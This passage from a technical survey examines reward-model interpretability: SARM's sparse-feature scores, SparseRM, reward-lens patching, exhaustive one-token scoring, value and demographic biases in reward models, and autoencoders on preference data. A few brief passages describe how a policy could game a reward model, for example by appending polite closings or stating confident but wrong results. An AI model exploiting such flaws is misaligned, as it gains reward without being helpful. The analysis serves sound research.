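Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the last token of the response, and $w_i$ is that feature's weight. Training freezes the encoder and updates the weights $w_i$ and the remaining lower layers on about 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Unlike ArmoRM, SARM needs no attribute ratings.

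Suppose a response activates three features, to which we give invented labels.

| Feature | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Encourages illegal acts | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Calculations | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Score | | | 0.5 |

If a developer thinks the penalty is too harsh and halves the negative weight to −0.4, the score rises to 0.9. Responses that don't activate that feature keep their old scores.

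In this design, a feature's contribution is also its causal effect on the score. Nothing comes after the reward head, so switching off the second feature raises the score by exactly 0.8. The sum has no unexplained remainder, because the features are the only input to SARM's head and anything the encoder misses cannot affect the score.

To check a real score, a person has to read 192 terms. The list could probably be shorter. In a smaller SARM based on a three-billion-parameter Llama, cutting the active features from 144 to 48 lowered its RewardBench 2 score only from 62.5 to 62.0.

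### Results on RewardBench 2

The larger SARM has 4.3 billion parameters after half of its layers were removed. The table compares it with two variants and two earlier reward models.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| SARM | 73.6 |
| SARM, autoencoder trained on every token | 71.5 |
| SARM, randomly initialized encoder | 68.4 |
| Skywork-Reward | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM | 66.5 |

SARM beat Skywork-Reward, an ordinary reward model trained on the same preference pairs with the full eight-billion-parameter network. About 70 percent of its lead comes from one of the benchmark's six categories, which covers questions with several equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues rank SARM first among the models they compare, but they omit URM, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and Skywork-Reward-V2, which all score higher on the same benchmark. The result still shows that a reward model can compute its score from sparse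 features and remain competitive with ordinary models of its generation.

It doesn't show that the features made SARM more accurate. Testing that would require training the same half-network with an ordinary reward head on the same data, and the paper doesn't report such a control. Cutting the network by itself seems to lower the score only slightly. The smaller SARM scored 62.5 with features read at layer 14 of 28 and 62.9 with features read at the last layer. Layer 7 was too early, with a score of 36.2.

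In the most informative variant, Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, and accuracy fell by 5.2 points. They conclude that SARM depends on the structured features the autoencoder learned. But the random version still scored higher than ArmoRM, even though there was no particular reason to expect its features to match human concepts. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the terms in the sum mean anything to a person.

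### What the feature labels describe

To label the features, Zhang and colleagues ran the finished SARM on the responses in RM-Bench, collected texts that activated each feature, and asked GPT-4o to describe what the texts had in common and rate how consistent they were. The table shows some of the published examples.

| Label | Weight | A text that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | A chemistry solution that ends with a boxed answer |
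| General advice | +0.00076 | A comparison of two books that ends with "Happy reading!" |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | A joke in which a bartender calls the customers sausages |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Instructions to delete the evidence of a hack |

The signs of the weights are sensible, since features with desirable labels raise the score and features with undesirable labels lower it. The weights alone don't show how much each feature matters, because a feature's contribution also depends on its activation, which the examples don't include.

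Some of the labels look doubtful. GPT-4o found no clear deviation from the theme of communication, privacy and ethics in a polite offer of further help, which has little to do with ethics. The "derogatory" feature was also active on advice to live frugally and use aliases. One sentence about reusable code activated both "calculations and programming" and "general advice", so a reader who sees both terms in a sum may count one quality twice.

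The "ethical considerations" feature could be a fault in the reward model. If the feature responds to polite closings, a policy could raise its score by ending every answer with one. Someone has to read the examples to notice this, because the label doesn't mention polite closings.

Another feature, labeled "numerical calculations and problem-solving", has a positive weight. Two of the texts that activated it appear to solve the same problem about heating water, but one gets 2,496 joules and the other 2,508. If the problem is the same, at least one answer must be wrong. The feature seems to detect that a response calculates something and states a result, so it would also raise the score of a wrong solution.

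Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a small study of mathematical reasoning, *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They trained an autoencoder on the internal states of a language model as it read 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions. Some of the autoencoder's features separated the two groups cleanly, but the groups also differed in completeness: 99 percent of the high-reward solutions contained a boxed answer, compared with 69 percent of the low-reward ones. A simple classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer scored 0.70 at telling the groups apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used the words of the full text scored about 0.84. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that most of the separation reflects whether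 a solution is complete, not how good the reasoning is.

A convincing label is weaker evidence of what an autoencoder has learned than it seems. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that keep one part at or near its random starting values. The restricted versions reconstructed internal states nearly as well (0.79 against 0.85 of the variance in one comparison), and their features received similar interpretability scores. A language model still described these features neatly, for example as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Zhang and colleagues could run the same check on SARM by having GPT-4o label the features of their random encoder. If those labels looked equally good, we could infer little from the labels in the table about what the trained autoencoder had learned.

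A stricter way to test a label is to give it to a second language model and have that model predict which new texts will activate the feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined this test and five other measures used to compare autoencoders. Scores on two of the six could get worse the longer an autoencoder trained, and Chanin advises against using those two. The label test gave nearly the same result each time it was repeated, but Chanin could not check whether better autoencoders score higher on it. That check requires artificial data with known features, and those features have no descriptions in words.

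### Training the layers below the features

What a feature responds to may change during reward training even though the encoder is frozen, because the sixteen layers below the encoder keep learning and change the states it receives. Suppose a feature originally responds to calculations. Reward training could alter the lower layers so that any confident conclusion produces the same pattern in the internal state, and the feature would then respond to confident conclusions too.

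Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by labeling the features after reward training, so the labels describe the finished model. But they trained the autoencoder to break down the original Llama's states into a few meaningful parts, and this may no longer work for the altered states. They don't report how well the autoencoder reconstructs the finished SARM's states, or how much accuracy is lost if the lower layers are frozen as well.

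Billions of opaque parameters produce SARM's features, just as they produce ArmoRM's attribute scores. SARM can show how much "harmful actions and advice" lowered a score, but not why the feature was active. SARM also has many more terms than ArmoRM, and nobody chose their names in advance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training an autoencoder without labels doesn't guarantee features that match the concepts people want.

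### Changing the weight of one safety feature

To show that developers can adjust SARM, the team used SAFER's method on the safety questions in RM-Bench to find the feature most strongly associated with safe responses. They multiplied that feature's weight by a constant and scored the responses in RewardBench 2 again. Scores rose clearly for the preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for all other responses, including the rejected responses to the same prompts.

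Zhang and colleagues take this as proof that the features are causally controllable. But in a weighted sum, multiplying a feature's weight by 3 must triple its contribution wherever it is active, so that part needs no experiment. The experiment does show that this feature is active mainly where it should be, which is encouraging because the team selected it on one benchmark and tested it on another. They tested only this one feature, chosen for its strong association with safety, and do not report whether the edit improved accuracy. If the feature detects refusals, for instance, a larger weight could also raise the scores of needless refusals.

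Neither the 2025 preprint nor the version that Zhang and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in March 2026 reports training a policy on SARM's scores. The "superior alignment performance" in the abstract refers to results on RewardBench 2. So we don't know whether a policy would exploit SARM's features, or whether changing a weight would change a policy's behavior as the developer intended.

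### SparseRM: a lighter variant

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, leave the language model frozen and use a published autoencoder, which avoids the problem of shifting features. They count how often each feature is active in preferred and rejected responses, then select the 128 features that most favor preferred responses and the 128 that most favor rejected ones. Each feature $j$ has a direction $d_j$, the vector that the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. SparseRM measures how far the internal state $h$ points along each of these directions:

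$$p_j = h \cdot d_j$$

A small network with 512 hidden units turns the 256 numbers into a score. Developers train only this network, which has less than 1 percent of the parameters that ordinary reward-model training would adjust. About 1,000 preference pairs are enough to train it.

The table shows how accurately it predicted preferences on two safety datasets and one on truthfulness, with different inputs to the small network.

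| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Selected feature directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| The whole internal state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The selected directions did slightly better than random ones and about as well as the whole state. Random directions had also done well in Luo and colleagues' experiments. The actual activations, which are the easiest numbers to interpret, did worse than the selected directions on all three datasets.

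SparseRM is also harder to read than SARM. Its small network can combine its 256 inputs in complicated ways, so nobody can read the score as a sum of contributions. People can still inspect which directions SparseRM uses, and Liu and colleagues call it interpretable, but most of their evidence concerns efficiency.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they trained policies. A policy wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, and SparseRM discarded the pair if it scored the supposedly incorrect answer higher. They then trained the policy on the remaining pairs with DPO, for up to five rounds. On SafeRLHF, accuracy was 78.1 percent without a filter, 78.7 percent with a filter that used the whole internal state and 79.9 percent with SparseRM. The three setups ranked in the same order on the other two datasets. These gains are small, and the safety tests measured only whether the policy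 assigned a higher probability to the better of two given responses. Filtering pairs also gives a policy much less opportunity to exploit a reward model than training the policy to maximize the model's score does.

### How reward-lens splits an ordinary score

Developers would have to replace their reward models to use SARM. reward-lens works on reward models that already exist, provided that the reward head is a weighted sum. Each layer of a language model has two components. The attention component moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Each component adds its output to the internal state, so the final state is the starting state plus everything the components have added. Applying the reward head to each of these pieces splits the score:

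$$r = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell} \left( w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell \right) + b$$

Here $h_0$ is the state before the first layer, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP components in layer $\ell$. A network with 32 layers therefore has 64 component contributions, plus the starting state and the constant. Most networks also rescale the final state just before the head is applied, and Nadaf treats this rescaling as part of the head. Computing the contributions for a preference pair takes about ten seconds.

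Nadaf applied the library to Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench in four categories: helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. For ArmoRM, the library replaces the nineteen attribute directions with their average and omits the gating network, so it analyzes an approximation of ArmoRM's real score.

In both models, the largest contributions usually came from the end of the network. The MLP in the last layer was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of the 200 pairs in every category that Nadaf lists. This alone doesn't show that the last few layers decide which response wins.

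### Contribution and causal importance

A component's contribution is what it adds to the score directly. Its causal importance is how much the score would change without it, including through its effects on later components. In SARM's sum the two are equal, but inside a network they can differ greatly.

A component's contribution to the reward can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose an early component detects that a response refuses a request, and a late component uses this information to add 2 points to the reward. The early component may contribute nothing, because the reward head does not use its output directly, yet removing it would lower the reward by 2 points. If two late components carry the same information and the network needs only one, both could have large contributions, but removing either would change the reward little.

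Nadaf measured causal importance through activation patching. He ran the network on the preferred response but replaced one component's output with its output from a run on the rejected response. If the score falls a lot, that component was important for the preference. Nadaf repeated this for all 64 components and compared the ranking by patching effect with the ranking by contribution, using a rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

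| Preference pair | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

This test used only the first preference pair in each category, so every number in the first three rows comes from a single example. For Skywork-Reward's helpfulness pair, the MLPs in the last three layers made the largest contributions, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points, but patching them had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first layer's MLP (30.3), the second layer's MLP (11.5) and the first layer's attention (6.1). For the correctness pair, attention components in the middle of the network had the largest effects.

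Three pairs are too few to establish that the correlation is negative in general. The result also depends on the statistic used. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation for ArmoRM's correctness pair is +0.42, which Nadaf attributes to a few extreme components. Still, if contributions reliably indicated causes, at least some of the six rank correlations should have been strongly positive, but the highest was 0.125. Nadaf recommends using contributions for exploration and patching for any causal claim.

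Patching may overstate the importance of the early layers. The library copies the component's output position by position, although the two responses have different words in those positions. In the first layers, this amounts to mixing up the words of two texts. Making the preferred response look like the rejected one should usually lower its score by about the average gap between them, which is 6.4 points in the helpfulness category. The effect of 30.3 points is nearly five times that gap, which suggests that the swap produced an internal state unlike any that a real text would produce. Nadaf acknowledges that patching can do this, and the library includes a check for it.

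A larger test is feasible. Patching all the components for one pair takes about half an hour on a single A100 chip, so 30 pairs in each of the three categories would take about 45 hours per model.

### Where preferences form in Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM

The library can also apply the reward head to the internal state after each layer, as if the network ended there. For each preference pair, Nadaf recorded how far through the network the score gap between the two responses first reached half its final size. The table gives the averages, where 0 is the beginning of the network and 1 is the end.

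| Category | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The preference appears late in every category in Skywork-Reward. It appears earlier in ArmoRM, and in most categories the point where it appears varies two to four times as much between pairs.

ArmoRM's main components also differ more between categories. Nadaf compared the ten components with the largest contributions in each category. Any two categories shared at least nine of them in Skywork-Reward, but only six to eight in ArmoRM. This is consistent with ArmoRM evaluating different qualities separately, while Skywork-Reward has one general mechanism for preferring a response.

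Nadaf attributes these differences to ArmoRM's design. This is doubtful because ArmoRM uses the frozen layers of an ordinary reward model, so training on attributes can't have reorganized the components. The differences must come from the original model or from the direction the library uses to read its states, which for ArmoRM is only an average of nineteen directions. Running the same analysis on the original model with its original reward head would distinguish between these explanations.

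Early layers can still be important when the preference appears late. The measurement shows only when the preference becomes visible to the reward head, and information can be present much earlier in a form that the head doesn't read. SteerRM substantially changed Skywork-Reward's choices by switching off features in the first ten layers. SARM reaches competitive accuracy with half of a network, although Zhang and colleagues trained its layers for that purpose.

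Nadaf also looked for directions in the internal state that correspond to concepts, by comparing states for texts that differ in a quality such as confidence. In Skywork-Reward, the directions for all six concepts pointed partly the same way as the reward head, and adding any of them to the internal state raised the score. Agreement raised it most, but in two direct tests of whether the model rewards flattery, responses that agreed with a false claim got lower scores. Confidence and hedging also raised the score, although they are nearly opposites, so the directions probably include something besides the qualities they are named after.

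The experiment that added these directions seems to provide little extra evidence. For each of the six concepts, adding the direction changed the score by about 2.9 times the concept's alignment with the reward head. We would expect this constant ratio if the directions were added just before the head. In that case, the result follows from the alignment and isn't an independent test of causation.

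### Splitting an existing score into features

reward-lens could in principle give existing reward models a sum like SARM's. If an autoencoder reconstructs the final state from features with activations $z_i$ and directions $d_i$, then

$$r \approx \sum_i z_i \, (w \cdot d_i) + \text{constant}$$

and $w \cdot d_i$ plays the role of SARM's weight. The sum is only approximate because the reward head still reads the whole state, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Nadaf built this function into the library but has not yet run the experiment, so nobody knows how much of a score such a sum would explain.

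The answer probably depends on the layer. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced Llama-3-8B's internal state at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers, and checked how often the altered network predicted the same next token as the original.

| Layer | Same most likely token |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1% |
| 16 | 18% |
| 24 | 47% |
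| 30 | 67% |

They also used the reconstruction to compute an upper limit on the original network's prediction error. For layers 4 to 16, this limit was no better than the error from guessing every token with equal probability, and more data could not have lowered it enough to make it informative. The limit was informative from layer 20 onward. Reconstructions at early layers were less accurate, and the remaining layers amplified their errors. The layers differed much less in GPT-2 Small, so researchers need to measure this difference for each network and autoencoder.

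These results do not apply directly to SARM, which never uses a reconstruction. They also measure only whether the network behaves the same, not whether the features' labels are right. SteerRM's reconstructions instead got worse in the later layers, probably because its autoencoders came from the base language model, not the reward model. To split an existing reward model's score into features, researchers would therefore do best to train an autoencoder on that model's last layers. Nadaf estimates that this takes 8 to 24 hours per layer on one A100.

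## Scoring every one-word answer: what reward models value and where they got it

SARM and reward-lens split a score into parts, but people still have to work out what each part means. A list of answers ranked by score is easier to understand. Researchers can score many possible answers to one question and look at the top and bottom of the list, though they normally try only the answers they think of. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) limits the answers to a single token, which leaves few enough to score every one.

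### The greatest thing ever

The Oxford team had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as a response to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens and those built on Gemma 2 have about 256,000, including English words, fragments of words, text in other languages, emoji and computer code. The ten models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and ranked high on RewardBench. They included ArmoRM, URM, two versions of QRM and three of Skywork-Reward.

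The same search is less informative on a fine-tuned chatbot, whose most probable first tokens were mostly common openings such as "The" and "A".

The table compares two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data.

| | Built on Gemma (2 billion parameters) | Built on Llama (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | "LOVE" (4.6), "felicity", "sonder", "wonder", "hope" | "freedom" (3.4), "LOVE" (3.3), "LIFE", "imagination", "opportunity" |
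| Among the lowest | Words for violent crimes, slurs, "Hitler" | Code such as ".assertFalse" (−11.4), "homosexuals" (−11.3) |

Few people would have thought to test "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as complex as one's own. The Gemma and Llama models differ even more in their lowest-scoring tokens than in their highest. Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training had more influence on the Gemma model and helpfulness training had more on the Llama model.

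Among the ten reward models, those with similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard tended to rank the tokens similarly. A shared base model made the rankings slightly more alike.

### Positive and negative questions

The team repeated the search with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest", and compared the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative each word is. For "greatest", positive words scored higher, as expected. The scores also differed more between mildly and very positive words than between mildly and very negative ones. Eight of the ten models showed this pattern for "greatest", and nine did for "best". For "worst", the pattern reversed on average, but only in five of the ten models.

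Christian and colleagues compare this with human choices. People choosing between two holidays focus more on the attractions, while people who must cancel one focus more on the drawbacks. RLHF raters normally pick the better response, so the team worries that reward models learn to distinguish good responses from one another but not bad ones from worse ones. They did not test this by training a reward model on answers to "which is worse?" A simpler explanation is that any negative word is a wrong answer to a question about the greatest thing, and the training data may do little to teach a model to rank wrong answers by how unpleasant they are.

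Some answers scored similarly on opposite questions. "Depends", "impossible" and "sonder" scored well as both the best and the worst thing ever, and code scored badly as both.

### Common words

More frequent English words tended to get higher scores. Positive words are more common than negative ones, so the team checked whether frequency still mattered after accounting for how positive a word is. The table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant effect.

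| Question | Frequency alone | Accounting for how positive the word is |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest | 8 | 5 |
| Best | 10 | 2 |
| Worst | 7 | 8 |

The positivity of common words explains most of the effect for "best" but none of it for "worst", so many of these models do seem to overvalue common words, at least for "worst". Christian and colleagues suspect that the tendency comes from the base models, which learned to predict text and therefore assign higher probabilities to common words. They also suggest that it may contribute to the generic style of many chatbots.

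### A human ranking and longer answers

To compare the scores with human opinion, the team used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two Wikipedia topics and asks which they rank higher. More than 12,000 users had made 1.8 million choices among over 7,000 topics. The team scored the same topics as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the users, which means they agreed on about 65 percent of pairs. Between two reward models it averaged 0.55, or about 78 percent. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first. ArmoRM ranked the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first, and another model's top answer was "Sports bra".

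| Topic | Rank among users | Average rank among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Models and users agreed less on the ranking of the users' 100 lowest-ranked topics ($\tau = 0.08$) than on that of their 100 highest (0.19). Most models ranked the Holocaust, which users put last, substantially higher. This fits the concern that reward models distinguish poorly among bad things.

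EloEverything is an imperfect standard. Its users are volunteers who don't represent the population, they see a picture of each topic, and they could take "rank higher" to mean either "better" or "more important". The second reading may explain why the universe ranks first.

The team also searched for longer answers with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that other researchers developed to find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. It starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the gradient of the score to propose replacements. It can't try every string, so better answers may exist. On the small Gemma model, "LOVE" between two pairs of asterisks, the Markdown code for bold text, scored 9.0, about twice as much as "LOVE" alone. SteerRM tries to remove this kind of bias toward formatting. Many of the highest-scoring longer strings were ungrammatical, such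 as one that included praise for "authentic Love" and ended "Cheers friend!"

The drift penalty would keep a policy from writing most such strings, and most one-word answers too. Reward models learn from full responses to ordinary requests, so their scores for an isolated fragment of code may have no bearing on how they train a chatbot. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) note in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that it is unclear how the one-word results extend to prompts that represent real use. Christian and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not formally test effects such as framing on longer answers.

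### Words for groups of people

The low scores for "homosexuals" and "Black people" are the most troubling results of the search. Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training caused them by accident. If the names of minority groups appear mostly in abusive responses, which raters reject, a reward model can learn to penalize the names themselves. The team did not check this against the training data, but their search for longer answers supports it. "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring strings for both the greatest and the worst thing ever. The reward model seems to penalize the word in any context, which the team calls linguistic erasure. If it had only learned to associate Jews with bad things, the word should have scored well as an answer to "worst".

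Experiments that change only the group are better evidence of bias, because naming any ethnic group as the greatest thing ever would be an odd answer. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) added sentences such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to otherwise identical responses, which changed reward models' preferences. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examines bias against African American Language. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested a reward model on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias. The model's accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups, ranging from 33 to 55 percent across nationalities.

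In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) gave 27 reward models pairs of sentences in which one repeats a stereotype and the other contradicts it. Leading models preferred the sentence that contradicts the stereotype for race and religion, but the one that repeats it for gender and occupation. These preferences nearly cancel when averaged, so a single bias score close to zero can make a biased model look neutral. Among 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (a correlation of 0.56) but gender stereotypes less (−0.37).

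In a separate safety test, ArmoRM chose the safer response in 90.5 percent of comparisons in its best category but only 76.4 percent of those about discrimination. ArmoRM's nineteen attributes include "is safe", but a single safety score does not show this difference between categories.

A bias in a reward model does not always affect the policy. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. A Skywork reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. Under GRPO, this bonus would cancel out if it were the same for every response to a prompt, but it was larger for responses that the policy had written for prompts that mention a white or male person.

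Suppose mentioning a man in the prompt raises the reward for brief, direct advice by 1.5 points and the reward for gentle reassurance by 0.5. GRPO cancels the average bonus of 1 point, but the remaining difference still trains the policy to give men more direct advice. Demir and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning improved responses overall but widened the differences in quality between groups.

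Their remedy compares the answers to two matched prompts, $x$ and $x'$, in cases where race or gender should not matter. If $y$ and $y'$ are the policy's answers, and $\tau$ rewrites an answer to refer to the other group, training also minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

Each bracket compares scores under the same prompt, so a bonus that depends only on the prompt cancels out. Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduced the differences without lowering overall quality, but the reward model itself remained biased.

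### Freedom, love and the base model

The contrast between "LOVE" and "freedom" in the first table could be a quirk of two small reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether it comes from the base models. They used a word list from psychology that sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship). They scored these words with the same ten reward models, using 27 versions of the positive question and 27 of the negative one.

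The six models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than the four built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the negative questions. The effects were of medium size, and they describe only how the two groups compare with each other. The Llama models' ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

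The results from a second word list were less clear. For positive questions, the Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse when the question was negative, so they may not reflect values.

The researchers found the contrast by ranking every token, and only then chose a word list to measure it. Named attributes could not have revealed it. ArmoRM's nineteen attributes do not include agency or communion, and two reward models could differ on both while giving matching scores for helpfulness and honesty.

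They next looked at the language models the reward models were built from. Llama gave relatively higher probabilities to agency words as answers to the positive questions, and Gemma did the same for communion words. This held for both the instruction-trained versions and the original ones, which had learned only to predict text.

The team also turned the difference between two language models into a reward. Solved for the reward, the formula for the best policy in RLHF becomes

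$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. This is the reward that would turn model $\pi_1$ into model $\pi_2$. With Gemma as $\pi_1$ and Llama as $\pi_2$, it describes what Llama values more than Gemma does. The raw formula gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would write, so the team weighted the logarithm by the average probability of the token:

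$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi_1 + \pi_2)(\log \pi_2 - \log \pi_1)$$

A word with a probability of 0.1 in Gemma and 0.4 in Llama scores $0.25 \times 1.39$, or 0.35. A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million has a much larger log ratio, 9.2, but its weighted score is practically zero. To test the measure, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer the questions with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". The measure ranked all ten highest.

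In a comparison of a three-billion-parameter Llama with a two-billion-parameter Gemma across the about 85,500 tokens they share, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, above only the marker for bold text. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion, and the gap generally grew with model size.

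### How much preference data it takes

The ten public reward models differ in their training as well as their base models, so the team trained new ones from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the beginning, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. The Gemma model came to give higher scores to agency words such as "choice", and the Llama model to communion words such as "families".

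They then varied the amount of data from another source between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs. More data reduced the gap, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs. The source of the data made little difference.

Other comparisons suggest that 100,000 pairs will not always be enough. A reward model built on Qwen favored communion even more than the one built on Gemma, and its gap with the Llama model persisted at the largest amount of data. Two public reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its values. The Oxford team trained its own models with low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the parameters might remove more of the inherited difference.

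These experiments give good evidence that the base model causes the difference, because nothing else varied. They don't show that anyone would notice the difference in a chatbot, because the team inferred effects on chatbots from the highest-scoring words and did not train a policy on any of these reward models. A policy also starts from a base model with its own values, and the drift penalty keeps the policy close to those values.

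### Sparse features of the preference data

Reward models also get their values from preference data, which researchers can examine directly. Movva and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on this data instead of on a reward model's internal states. They used seven datasets and removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions.

For each preference pair, a commercial embedding model turned each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The team subtracted one list from the other and trained an autoencoder on the differences, with 32 features per dataset and about four active for any pair. A feature's sign shows which response has more of the quality that feature tracks. GPT-5 proposed a label for each feature, and a smaller model applied the label to 300 new pairs to test whether the label matched the feature's activity. The team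 dropped labels that failed.

Up to this point the method ignores which response people preferred, so it shows what a dataset is able to measure. If no two responses differ in how secular they are, for instance, the labels can't reveal a preference about that. To find out what people did prefer, the team fitted

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

where $z_j$ is the feature, $\ell$ is the difference in length between the responses, and $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ are fitted numbers. The length term keeps a feature from getting credit merely because it goes along with longer answers.

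All the features together predicted preferences with an average score of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same data and 0.5 for guessing. The features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. This share ranged from 93 percent on LMArena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots, to 30 percent on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Riggs used.

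The labels agreed fairly well with human judgment. In one dataset, some raters had explained their choices in writing, and 60 percent of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33 percent for four inactive features chosen at random. The autoencoder produced an average of 18 distinct features with reliable labels per dataset, while principal component analysis, the technique behind Luo and colleagues' decomposed reward models, produced fewer than five.

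### Undesirable preferences and relabeling

The table shows how much a feature changed a response's chance of winning, after accounting for length.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual descriptions or roleplay | −14 points |
| LMArena | Uses Markdown formatting | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
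| Community Alignment | Emphasizes environmental sustainability | −34 points |

Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the strongest refusals and found that the refusal was usually appropriate, while the preferred response often contained unsafe material. The penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF is consistent with Riggs's finding that a reward model trained for helpfulness and harmlessness scored "I don't know" lower.

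The examples suggest that raters disliked the topic of sustainability because it was irrelevant to what users had asked. One user had asked for ideas about formal clothes and got a response about renting or buying second-hand. Political opposition seems a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the raters described their politics as center or left. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability everywhere, including in answers to questions about it.

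Preferences also conflicted across datasets. For example, Reddit and LMArena users liked flippant jokes, but HH-RLHF's raters did not. Developers who mix such datasets may be training on contradictory preferences without knowing it.

The team used the refusal feature to correct the LMArena data. A three-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original labels got 8.9 percent of RewardBench 2's safety questions right, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The team then swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained the model again. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2 percent, and its accuracy on other questions changed by no more than the margin of error. The safety score is still low, but the gain came from changing a small set of labels that a person could read first.

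When the team removed every pair in which either response explicitly refused (8.8 percent of the data), the preference for sexual content was as strong as before, so filtering out refusals would not have solved the whole problem.

The same correction changed LMArena's ranking of chatbots. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. Relabeling replaces the users' stated choices with the developers' judgment, which is easier to defend for dangerous requests than for matters of taste.

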